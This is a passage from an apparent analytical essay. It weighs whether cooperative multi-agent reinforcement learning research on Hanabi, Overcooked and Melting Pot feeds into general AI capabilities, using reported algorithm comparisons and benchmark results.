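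Brown doubts that the game methods could have been extended that far. He told Latent Space that the poker approach breaks down when there are too many hidden possibilities, as in Stratego, where each player has 40 concealed pieces. Even if researchers fixed that, he said, the methods would not make language models superhuman at competitive programming.

Others were also working on longer computation before Brown joined OpenAI. He told Latent Space about a meal in late 2021 with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Brown argued that language models needed a general way to reason and expected it to take a long time to find. Sutskever agreed about the need but thought the problem might not be so hard. Brown later learned that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on it with reinforcement learning, and he credits their work with laying foundations for the reasoning models.

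Researchers elsewhere had found simpler ways to use extra computation that don't depend on a cooperative game. Brown's 2026 slides include chain-of-thought prompting, a 2022 technique that gets a model to write out intermediate steps, and Minerva, a language model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent when researchers took the most common of its many answers.

Hanabi therefore mainly provided supporting evidence for an idea that poker and Go had already established. It may also have been useful practice, since SPARTA gave Brown and his colleagues experience of search with partners and a place to test CICERO's planner. But Brown became convinced of the idea through poker, and OpenAI had started its own work on reasoning before he arrived. Without the Hanabi benchmark, reasoning models would probably have appeared at about the same time and in much the same form.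 A first-hand account from inside OpenAI that traced a specific training decision to the Hanabi work would change that estimate.

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists Brown as an adviser, which gives the field a personal connection to a leading AI company. Ideas could pass through that connection in either direction, but it is not evidence that cooperation research produced o1 or that the foundation had any part in his work on it.

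At OpenAI, Brown started a team whose work includes cooperation and competition among many AI agents. He told Latent Space that the team's approach is very different from earlier multi-agent research, much of which he thinks relies too heavily on hand-made rules. He once thought a program must model other agents explicitly, as SPARTA does, but now expects models to develop an understanding of others on their own as they get larger.

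## A standard single-agent algorithm on four cooperative benchmarks

Researchers brought search to Hanabi from poker, and most of SAD's strength came from parts that other researchers had built for single agents. Two cases are not enough to show which way methods usually move between general and cooperative reinforcement learning. A broader test is to compare an algorithm that wasn't designed for cooperation with several that were, on several benchmarks. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), already a standard way to train single agents.

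### PPO and its multi-agent version

PPO is a policy-gradient method. The agent acts for a while with its current policy, and a second network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. An action's advantage is the reward that followed it minus this estimate. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Experience is slow to collect, and making many updates from the same batch would reduce how much is needed. But *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) warns that this often changes the policy so much that it ruins it.

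PPO removes the incentive for large changes. Let r be the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability the old policy gave it, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" holds r between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 10 per cent and turned out well. The objective grows until the probability reaches 12 per cent and is flat from there on, so this batch gives no reason to go further. For an action that turned out badly, the objective is flat below 8 per cent. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If a bad action has become more likely, the unclipped term applies in full and pushes the probability back down.

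Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on tasks that involved no cooperation. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 without the clipping. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, had the best scores at the end of training in 28, compared with 19 for PPO.

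There are two simple ways to use PPO for a team. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent's policy and value function both use only that agent's observations. In multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), the value function uses the whole state of the game during training. In Hanabi, for example, its input includes the acting player's own cards, while the policy's input does not. Agents need the value function only in training, so afterwards each can act on its own observations. Multi-agent researchers had already developed this arrangement, known as centralised training with decentralised execution, so MAPPO comes mostly, but not entirely, from single-agent research.

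### Value decomposition

The best-known rival, QMIX, did come from work on cooperation. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) write in *JaxMARL* that combat tasks from the video game StarCraft led to its creation. QMIX addresses a problem that single agents don't have. The whole team receives one reward, so no agent can easily tell whether its own action helped.

Value-decomposition methods learn a separate value Q_a for each agent's actions and combine these into a value for the team. An early version, VDN, adds them up. *QMIX* (2018) allows a much wider range of combinations,

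Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ), with ∂f/∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a,

where f is a small network whose weights depend on the state of the game. The condition means that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. If every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team therefore ends up with the best joint action according to Q_team. Ten agents with ten actions each have 10 billion joint actions, but they need to compare only 100 values.

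The condition also limits what QMIX can represent, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. An agent's ranking of its own actions has to stay the same whatever the other agents do at that moment. In the lever game, pulling the fourth lever is better than pulling the seventh if the partner pulls the fourth, but worse if the partner pulls the seventh, so QMIX cannot reproduce the payoffs exactly.

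Even QMIX is partly borrowed from single-agent methods, though its mixing function is new. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) describes QMIX's training as much like that of DQN, a single-agent Q-learning method known for playing Atari games.

### The results on four benchmarks

Most academics studying cooperation had preferred methods such as QMIX, which learn repeatedly from stored experience, because they believed PPO needed too much data. PPO's successes in team games, such as OpenAI's Dota 2 program, had used enormous amounts of computation, whereas Yu and colleagues used one desktop computer with one graphics card.

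Yu and colleagues tested PPO on four benchmarks. In the particle worlds, simple agents on a flat surface spread out to cover landmarks or tell each other where to go. In the StarCraft challenge, 2 to 27 units, each controlled by its own agent, fight a computer-controlled enemy on one of 23 maps. Google Research Football provides short attacking scenarios, and the fourth benchmark is the full game of Hanabi in self-play. They compared PPO with algorithms including QMIX and, in football, CDS, which adds its own reward to the game's. They tuned QMIX with as large a search as they used for PPO, but took the Hanabi scores for SAD and VDN from an earlier paper by Hu and Foerster.

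| Task | MAPPO | IPPO | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, "corridor" map, games won (%) | 100.0 | 98.4 | QMIX 84.4 |
| StarCraft, 27 marines against 30, games won (%) | 93.8 | 69.5 | QMIX 39.1 |
| StarCraft, 8 mixed units against 9, games won (%) | 84.4 | 82.8 | QMIX 82.8 |
| Football, three attackers against one defender, success (%) | 88.0 | same as MAPPO | CDS 76.6 |
| Football, corner kick, success (%) | 65.5 | same as MAPPO | QMIX 16.1 |
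| Hanabi, two players, average score | 23.89 | 24.00 | SAD 23.87 |
| Hanabi, five players, average score | 23.04 | 20.75 | SAD 22.06 |

In the particle worlds, MAPPO and QMIX performed about equally well. The football columns are identical because each player already sees the whole pitch. MAPPO compared less favourably with RODE, a newer StarCraft method, than with QMIX. With the same amount of experience, MAPPO matched or outperformed RODE on 10 of 14 maps, but on the map with 8 units against 9, RODE won 96.8 per cent of games and the better of two MAPPO versions won 75.0 per cent.

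IPPO's scores are better evidence than MAPPO's of whether methods flow from single-agent to multi-agent research or the other way, because IPPO's only feature designed for teams is a network shared by the agents. IPPO came close to MAPPO on most StarCraft maps and matched it in two-player Hanabi. It fell more than two points behind in five-player Hanabi, so MAPPO's whole-state value function, which came from multi-agent research, does help when the team is larger.

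PPO did need some adjusting to train teams. Researchers training single agents commonly split a batch into 32 or 64 parts and train on it tens of times. Yu and colleagues found that teams learn badly this way, perhaps because each agent's partners change too much between batches. On 22 of the 23 StarCraft maps, leaving the batch whole gave the best results, and they recommend at most ten passes on hard tasks. They also advise keeping ε below 0.2, using large batches, rescaling the value function's targets as rewards change, and giving that function both the global state and the agent's own view. Some of their other settings came from studies of single-agent training.

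Their benchmarks were all cooperative, offered only discrete actions and mostly used identical agents. In a later preliminary comparison on a StarCraft-like game, Overcooked and the particle worlds, Rutherford and colleagues also found that PPO methods clearly outscored QMIX and VDN. They left out Hanabi because storing the experience that Q-learning needs took too much memory.

### A contrary result from Hanabi

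In *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022) found that PPO did worse than vanilla policy gradient, a simpler method that also uses advantages but has no clipping. Over five training runs, vanilla policy gradient averaged 23.72 points in two-player games and got a perfect score in 44.5 per cent of them, compared with 20.66 points and 13.5 per cent for PPO. A still simpler version without a value function averaged 19.09 points. PPO learned fastest at the start but then stopped improving, and Grooten and colleagues suspect that clipping kept it stuck in mediocre strategies.

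However, the players in this experiment could see their own cards, and their hints were random. That removes the need to communicate, which is what makes Hanabi a test of cooperation. PPO's score of 20.66 in this easier game is also well below the 23.89 that MAPPO reached in the full game, which suggests a problem with the set-up more than with PPO. Grooten and colleagues used ε = 0.2 and batches of about 1,000 moves, both against the advice of Yu and colleagues, and acknowledge that they tried few settings.

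The result weakens any claim that PPO is the best algorithm for Hanabi. But it gives little support to the idea that cooperation needs its own algorithms, since vanilla policy gradient is older than PPO and just as general.

### Methods that moved the other way

When an imported algorithm wins, it shows that progress in general reinforcement learning can raise cooperation scores without much specialised work. This is better evidence that general progress raises cooperation scores than that cooperation research advances general capabilities. But the scores don't measure what other fields adopt from cooperation research. Cooperation researchers could borrow their best algorithm and still produce something that others adopt, so whether they do needs separate evidence.

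Fast simulation, another plausible contribution of multi-agent benchmarks to general AI, also relies on a method from general research. Rutherford and colleagues rewrote Hanabi, Overcooked and other environments in JAX, a programming library that lets the game and the training run on the same graphics chip. A single training run became about 14 times faster, and the time per run fell by a factor of up to 12,500 when many ran at once. They based their design on PureJaxRL, a single-agent system that had already achieved a 4,000-fold gain in the same way. Someone training a single agent could already use PureJaxRL.

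Language models are more important to examine, because a multi-agent method that improved their training could affect very capable systems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work on training language models in multi-agent systems. It concludes that the vocabulary comes from older multi-agent research, while the algorithms come from single-agent training of language models. One person selected the 84 works it draws on, so the survey is an informed reading of the field rather than a count.

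The algorithms are PPO and its relative GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. GRPO has the model answer the same prompt several times and calculates each answer's advantage as (R − μ)/σ, where R is the answer's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. It needs no value function. A multi-agent version called MAGRPO scores whole team attempts and gives every agent the same advantage. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) explains that this avoids a centralised value function, which is computationally demanding and unstable at the scale of language models. MAGRPO therefore keeps the general part of MAPPO but drops the centralised value function, which came from cooperation research. An unrelated paper on wireless networks, also called *MAGRPO* (2026), takes GRPO from language models and applies it to the control of cooperating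 devices.

Some ideas have moved in the other direction, from cooperative reinforcement learning to language-model agents. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) adapts the practice of working out each agent's share of a team's result, and expresses that share as written feedback to the agents. Its experiments are on cooperative tasks, so the gains it reports don't establish an improvement in general capability.

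Work at industrial scale has so far avoided training several agents together. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the company Moonshot, describes an "agent swarm" in which an orchestrator agent splits a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. Training changes only the orchestrator. The sub-agents stay frozen, and the orchestrator treats their output as part of its environment, which makes the task a single-agent one. Kimi Team chose this design because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a result and because training all of them together is unstable. QMIX and MAPPO were designed to deal with such difficulties.

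The swarm made the system more capable. Its score on WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, rose from 72.7 to 79.0 per cent, and it finished such searches up to 4.5 times faster. Teams of agents can therefore be valuable to industry without using any algorithm developed on a cooperation benchmark.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that *SPIRAL*, a multi-agent method that trains a language model through self-play, improves the model's mathematics and general reasoning. But the games are purely competitive, so the gains should be attributed to competition rather than cooperation.

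*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) is the closest thing to a documented case of the reverse, in which an algorithm developed for cooperative tasks helped raise scores on unrelated tests. It uses QMIX, which was developed for StarCraft tasks, to decide how language-model agents in a team should connect with one another. With the open model GPT-OSS:120B, it averaged 72.73 per cent over seven tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning, compared with 55.46 per cent for a fixed arrangement in which the agents debate. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 66.90 and 54.03 per cent.

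It is less clear how much QMIX contributes to the result. The method improves how a team uses its models without making any individual model more capable. The debating team's connections are fixed in advance, so it differs from *Agent Q-Mix* in more than the learning rule. A system that learned its connections with PPO might do as well, and only a direct comparison with such a system could show what QMIX's mixing function adds.

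## Overcooked and cooperation with unfamiliar partners

Unlike Hanabi players, who have to interpret each other's hints, both players in Overcooked can see everything. The difficulty is sharing a small kitchen with someone whose habits they don't know. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the research version, Overcooked-AI, which simplifies a commercial video game. Two cooks on a grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving point, which earns the team 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The aim is to deliver as many soups as possible in the time allowed, which was 400 steps in the original experiments.

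There are five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate room, one better placed for filling the pots and the other for delivering soup. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where the cooks block each other unless they move in the same direction. Forced Coordination gives one cook the onions and dishes and the other the pots and the serving point, so neither can deliver a soup alone. Counter Circuit is a larger loop where cooks can carry onions around but save time by passing them across the counter in the middle.

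### Training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues asked why self-play, which had produced agents that beat people at Go, might not produce good partners for them. In a competitive game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent loses nothing when the opponent blunders. In one of their examples, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In a common-payoff game, a mistake hurts both players, so an agent that counts on its partner to help it reach an 8-point outcome may end up with 1.

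To test this, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the games into two sets. They trained one network on each set to copy the human moves, a technique called behaviour cloning. One network became a practice partner for a human-aware agent, which learned with PPO, at first in self-play and then increasingly with that network. The other stood in for an unfamiliar person in the tests. The comparison agents were trained through self-play and through population-based training, in which several agents learn together and altered copies of the best replace the worst.

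The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the human stand-in they struggled to outperform a network that imitated people. The human-aware agent did much better. The stand-in's clumsy play could not explain the whole drop, because an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored far higher with it than the self-play agents did.

The result was weaker with real people. Sixty participants each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-aware agent outscored both rivals in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people narrowed the difference by learning to work around the self-play agents' habits. Some habits were hard to work around, such as in Asymmetric Advantages, where the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled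 the other.

A cloned network plays erratically, so practice with it exposes an agent to many more situations. They also considered whether this variety might matter more than the network's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, and suggested training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens to see whether self-play would then be enough.

### A varied population of partners

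Recording human games is expensive. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a varied set of artificial partners to train an agent. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), first trains 32 agents separately in self-play, so that they settle on different habits. It keeps three versions of each: the untrained network, a checkpoint from when the agent reached half its final score, and the fully trained agent. A new agent then trains with all 96. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

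FCP agents needed practice with unskilled partners to cooperate well. When paired with a network that imitated people, FCP teams delivered 10.6 soups per game, but 4.7 if the agent had practised only with fully trained partners. When the partner moved at random, teams delivered 8.6 soups, but 1.0 without practice with unskilled partners. Starting from 32 self-play agents instead of 4 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but starting from 128 raised them only to 10.8.

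In the study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents of different types. They delivered more soups on average with an FCP agent than with agents trained through self-play, jointly in a population, or with a human model. They also preferred FCP to each of the others, though the preference over the human-model agent was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, the FCP agent used them almost equally, much as people do, with 55.5 per cent of its use going to one pot, while the other agents strongly favoured one. This study's human model was trained on about a third as many recorded games per kitchen as Carroll's, which may have weakened the agent trained with it.

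FCP prepares an agent only for the kinds of behaviour its training partners show. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added kitchens with tomatoes as well as onions. When a person gathered only tomatoes, the FCP agent still added onions, producing worthless mixed soups. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) therefore looked for partners with distinct conventions. In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, its agent was the only one of four to score higher with them than an expert human partner did.

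### What the original kitchens tested

An agent can fail with a stranger because their conventions are incompatible or because the stranger creates a situation the agent has never seen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second problem with a variant of the cat-or-dog game from the work on off-belief learning. Bob still has to guess which pet Alice sees, but she can now press any of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can work out the answer whichever button Alice presses. Yet self-play agents fail with new partners, because each Bob has learned only about the bulbs lit by the Alice he trained with.

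Gessler and colleagues suspected that much of Overcooked was like this. They trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten more in self-play that began from varied situations. They collected these situations by repeatedly pairing the second group's agents with one another and saving every tenth state of play. The agents still learned only by playing with copies of themselves. The table gives the average scores.

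| Kitchen | Ordinary: own copy | Ordinary: other runs | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play to begin with. Varied starts nearly removed the gap in Forced Coordination and reduced it considerably in the two loops. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations and is unsuitable for measuring zero-shot coordination. This conclusion is a little too strong for the loops, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remain. The saved situations also came from the agents later paired in the tests, so they had already seen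 some of what their test partners would do.

Their version of the game, OvercookedV2, requires players to exchange information. Each cook sees only nearby squares, the required recipe changes, and often only one cook can see it. In some kitchens, that cook can give up points to reveal the recipe to the other. In others, the cooks must work out a code as they play, and their only feedback is a signal that a delivery has succeeded. Varied starts no longer solve the problem. In the simplest kitchen with a button for revealing the recipe, ordinary self-play agents averaged 154 points with copies of themselves and −55 with agents from other training runs, since wrong deliveries lose points. Varied starts raised the score with agents from other runs to −17, other-play raised it to 4, and FCP raised it to 46. Gessler and colleagues expect off-belief learning to do well in such kitchens but did not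 test it.

The FCP agent did cooperate better with people, and the participants noticed. But given this criticism, part of its advantage may have been ordinary robustness, which any agent needs when conditions differ from those in its training.

### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran an experiment close to the one Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and trained an agent across them through self-play with independent PPO. They excluded the five original kitchens from its training and gave every method the same 3 billion steps of experience.

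The comparison agents, including FCP and a newer method, E3T, each trained in one of the five original kitchens. E3T adds random moves to the partner's play and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. On 100 newly generated kitchens, both FCP and E3T scored zero. According to Jha and colleagues, such agents learn sequences like "go to the third square and interact" instead of learning that onions go in pots. The agent trained across kitchens could play in the new ones. It also had higher cross-play scores than the comparison agents in the five original kitchens, which it had not trained in. Training it for another 100 million steps in a single kitchen raised its score there but lowered its score in unfamiliar kitchens.

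Eighty people then played with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agent trained across kitchens outscored FCP but not E3T, which had trained in the kitchen being used. People still rated it a better partner than E3T. It collided with them less often and moved out of their way, sometimes giving up a delivery to do so. Jha and colleagues think it learned a general norm of avoiding collisions because doing so helps in almost any kitchen.

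If varied tasks can teach an agent to work with strangers, some of what looks like cooperative skill may come from general learning. A developer who trains agents on many tasks for commercial reasons would then also get some cooperative skill. Likewise, a researcher who wants a better cooperation score would have a reason to build varied training environments, which could improve agents in other ways.

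The experiment supports only a limited version of this idea. The generator moves the pots, onions, dishes and serving points, but takes its walls from the five original kitchens, and the recipe and rules never change. Every training task is cooperative, so the results don't show that a wide range of solitary tasks would have taught the agent to give way to a partner. More variety didn't always help, either. Combining varied kitchens with E3T's noisy partners cut the cross-play score in the original kitchens from about 131 to 28, perhaps because the harder training needed a larger network and more time.

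### Language models as cooks

Language models have general knowledge of kitchens and recipes, so researchers have had to make the game harder to test cooperation. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts two agents in separate areas with different equipment and a shared counter. Only one agent has the recipe, so it must ask the other to provide and prepare ingredients. The 30 tasks fall into six levels according to how many actions the helper must perform. Ten models from 2024 or earlier each played every task ten times, with the same model running both agents.

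GPT-4o completed 94 per cent of tasks at the lowest level, 68 per cent at level 3 and 4 per cent at level 6. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 88 to 6 per cent. Ten human participants were nearly perfect at every level. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do, but the pattern of failures is still informative.

To separate the causes, Sun and colleagues scored requests and responses by whether each one moved the task forward. Most models responded better than they initiated. This gap may reflect trouble following the recipe as well as weak communication, because a request has to specify the exact actions the helper should take, and an agent that has lost its place will ask for the wrong ones. Further tests of four models on level 3 tasks support this explanation. The models handled the first joint action well but did increasingly badly on later ones. Rewriting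 the recipe as explicit single actions raised accuracy but did not stop the decline. When the researchers moved a late action to the beginning, the models mostly got it right. Much of the problem was therefore keeping track of a long sequence, which an agent also has to do when working alone.

More recent experiments find failures of both planning and communication:

- *DuoCook* (2026) gives one vision-language model control of both cooks, so no message can go astray. Five models completed only 7.5 to 35 per cent of the orders on 20 maps. The two best still outscored a scripted program with privileged information, so the maps are hard for reasons other than communication. Each model played each map only once.
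- *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) examined 100 failures in Overcooked. In 96, the agents had taken on nearly identical jobs, while in only 3 did the part of the system that carries out instructions fail to follow them. Each agent's plan might have been sensible on its own, but the plans did not divide the work.
- *AgentWorld* (2026), a longer crafting game outside the Overcooked family, classified failures in the agents' messages. Outdated or redundant messages made up 37.7 per cent, and confusion about who had which role made up 16.4 per cent. These figures cover only communication, so they don't show how often planning was at fault.

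Duplicated work is the clearest evidence of a weakness specific to cooperation, since an agent working alone has no partner whose work it could duplicate. The importance of conventions also depends on the version of the game. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses a variant with chopping and several ingredients, and reports that many joint plans earn similar scores, so agents can fail by choosing different plans. Gessler and colleagues had found few such choices in most of the original onion-soup kitchens.

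### Whether the gains left the kitchen

None of these studies shows an Overcooked-trained agent improving at a task unrelated to coordination. For the early agents, the scores of zero in new kitchens are strong evidence against the training route, because their skill did not transfer even when only the layout changed. The agent trained across kitchens transferred what it learned, but only to the same job in other kitchens. It could not attempt a programming problem, because its input is a grid of kitchen squares and its output is one of six moves.

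Most of the methods came from outside Overcooked research. Strouse and colleagues trained agents with past versions of other agents, an idea they took from competitive games. Jha and colleagues credit robotics with the finding that varied training environments make a single agent more adaptable, and they showed that this variety also helps agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Their generator and training system can run 10 million steps a minute on one graphics chip, but they built it on the fast simulation library described in earlier sections. A developer of general agents could have used the underlying ideas without Overcooked.

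Some of the research on Overcooked came from industry. DeepMind funded the FCP study, and employees of the car maker Li Auto helped write *Collab-Overcooked*. *VS-Bench* (2025) includes the game in a set of tests for vision-language models. But none of these papers reports a developer training a general model on the game, which would be a much larger commitment than using it for research and evaluation.

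The measurement route has more support, at least for language models. At level 1 of *Collab-Overcooked*, the lowest level, the four Qwen2.5 models had success rates of 8, 32, 64 and 78 per cent, in order of increasing size. The small and large versions of Llama 3.1 scored 4 and 70 per cent. Larger models in a family are usually better at most things, so a developer could have raised these scores without studying cooperation. However, the relationship between general ability and these scores is far from exact. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 70 per cent at level 1 to 2 per cent at level 2, where GPT-4o scored 86 per cent. Sun and colleagues did not compare the scores with results on general tests, so the strength of the correlation is unknown.

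They suggest using their scores for requests and responses to improve models, especially small ones, but didn't train any. The failure analysis gives a reason to expect some transfer from such training, since a model that learned to keep its place in a long recipe might also do so in other long tasks. But it might just as well learn only the fixed workflows of these 30 recipes.

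## Melting Pot and the contests that followed

Both cooks in Overcooked want the same soup, so the only difficulty is working with a stranger. Melting Pot, a suite of games from DeepMind, tests agents with strangers whose interests may also conflict with theirs. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, with 21 games for two to sixteen players and about 85 tests. They worked with groups because this makes new tests easier to create. A fair test of learning needs problems the learner hasn't seen, which for a single game-playing agent usually means designing a new game. With several players, changing the other players is enough, and reinforcement learning can train the new ones with little human labour.

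### How the test works

Leibo and colleagues call a game without its players a substrate. It consists of the map, the objects and the rules, which agents have to discover from a small window of pixels. A researcher uses any method to train a group of agents, the focal population, in the substrate. The designers have already trained a second group, the background population, which the focal agents never meet in training. A substrate combined with a background population is a scenario, and researchers may use scenarios only for testing.

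In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the background bots, which tests whether their cooperation survives a few strangers. In visitor mode they are the minority and have to fit in with local habits. A third kind of test, universalization, fills every place with copies of one focal agent to see what happens if everyone behaves the same way. No agent learns during a test. The score is the average reward of the focal players,

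R = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ, summed over the m focal players,

where Rᵢ is the total reward player i can expect in one game. The bots' rewards don't count. Each focal player is an independent random draw from the population, so a researcher cannot count on having, say, two cleaners and five gatherers at the table.

The designers made the bots by rewarding them for particular events in the game and then combining the trained behaviours with simple program rules. One of these bots cleans a river only while others are cleaning it too.

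### Clean Up from training to test

That bot belongs to Clean Up, in which seven players share an orchard and a river. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Pollution builds up in the river and slows, then stops, the growth of apples. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, and anyone can take the apples that grow as a result. Players can also zap one another, which removes the victim from the game for 50 steps.

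Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms on every game. A3C is a standard method, V-MPO was a newer one with strong results on single-agent tasks, and OPRE was built for multi-agent learning. Each algorithm had a selfish version, in which agents maximized their own reward, and in most games a prosocial version, in which they maximized the group's average reward. In Clean Up, seven agents trained together for a billion steps. All three selfish groups ended with 0.0 points, since no apples grow unless somebody cleans. The prosocial V-MPO group earned 188.6 points per agent.

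The table shows the two V-MPO groups' test scores. The last column gives the score of selfish A3C agents trained directly on the test scenario. The designers call these agents exploiters and use their score as a rough upper limit.

| Situation | Selfish V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training group | 0.0 | 188.6 | – |
| Three agents visit four bots that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 | 722.6 |
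| Four agents host three bots that never clean | 0.0 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Six agents host one bot that cleans if another player does | 65.8 | 250.5 | 160.3 |
| Seven copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 | – |

Among bots that clean, even the selfish agents do well, because they only need to eat. Free riders cut the prosocial agents' score from 188.6 to 28.4. Their score fell to 13.5 among copies of a single agent, which suggests that the trained group had divided the work and no one agent could do all of it. The exploiters scored zero even though they had trained with the same bots used in the test, because each was rewarded only for its own apples.

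To compare scenarios, Leibo and colleagues rescale the results so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. Against the free riders, prosocial V-MPO gets 1, although it earns less than a sixth of what it earned in training. Prosocial OPRE, with 18.7 points, gets 0.66.

### When cooperative training backfires

Clean Up favours prosocial agents, but across the whole suite they did worse than selfish ones. In the stag hunt, two players who both choose stag get 4 points each, a player who chooses hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and a player who chooses stag alone gets nothing. Prosocial OPRE agents earned 41.6 points in training, compared with 29.5 for selfish ones. But among seven bots that mostly chose hare, the prosocial agent earned 2.4 and the selfish one 26.4, because the prosocial agent had trained only with cooperators and was unprepared for other players.

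Commons Harvest shows a similar reversal. Its apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so a greedy group soon runs out. In training, selfish V-MPO agents earned 16.3 points, while prosocial ones earned 65.7. Agents moving at random earned 30.0, presumably because they left more apples to regrow. When six of the sixteen players were aggressive bots that overharvested, the selfish agents still earned 15.9, but the prosocial ones dropped to 13.4.

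An agent can score well in some Melting Pot scenarios by exploiting others. One version of the prisoner's dilemma puts a single focal agent among seven bots that always cooperate, so the agent scores well by defecting. Selfish OPRE earned 28.2 points there, while prosocial OPRE earned 5.5. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how the background bots fare, and on average the bots did better alongside prosocial agents.

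These results complicate the argument that cooperation benchmarks advance agent capabilities by measuring them. In Clean Up, the same algorithm with the same amount of training earned either nothing or 188.6 points, depending on whose reward it maximized, so the gap in scores mainly reflects a difference in inclination.

The ranking of the algorithms fits the measurement route better. V-MPO came first in 2021, ahead of OPRE and A3C, although its lead came from competitive games and the three performed similarly in mixed-motive ones. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. This time A3C, renamed ACB, came first, V-MPO second and OPRE last. They think ACB gained most from PopArt, which rescales rewards so that the same settings work in games with very different scores. V-MPO had already used PopArt in 2021.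 If they are right, a general-purpose component raised scores more than an algorithm designed for multi-agent play did.

Agapiou and colleagues did not tune the algorithms carefully and warn against treating the ranking as definitive. The normalised scores are also unreliable in some scenarios, where the exploiters did no better than random agents, which makes the other agents' scores look too high. In Coins, a two-player game in which taking the other player's coins costs that player points, none of the algorithms learned to cooperate, yet all got good normalised scores because the random agent did so badly.

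### A cooperation suite as an ordinary learning benchmark

Agapiou and colleagues restrict the tests but say that "anything goes" in training. Beyond safety, they wanted research on AI capabilities to take more account of social consequences. They also proposed building advanced AI by reverse-engineering the social abilities that, in their view, set human intelligence apart. Under that plan, making agents more capable would be part of the purpose.

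*CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) used Melting Pot's games but not its tests. It builds on DreamerV3, a single-agent method that learns a world model, which is a network that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get. The agent then trains on experience that this model generates, so it needs much less real play. In the simplest multi-agent version, IDreamer, each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings. CoDreamer lets nearby agents exchange information, both when they predict what will happen and when they choose what to do.

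Toledo and Prorok chose four Melting Pot games, left out the scenarios with unfamiliar bots, and gave every agent the sum of all agents' rewards. The shared reward removed conflicts of interest, leaving a difficult problem of learning from pixels in a team. The agents had 500,000 steps of experience, a two-thousandth of what Leibo and colleagues had allowed. Independent PPO never got above 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while CoDreamer came close to 1 in a quarter of its runs and clearly outperformed IDreamer.

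CoDreamer is weak evidence for the method route because its most general component came from single-agent research. Its own contribution is communication between agents, so an agent with no neighbours in range behaves like an IDreamer agent. The technique could help a team of robots, but not an agent working alone.

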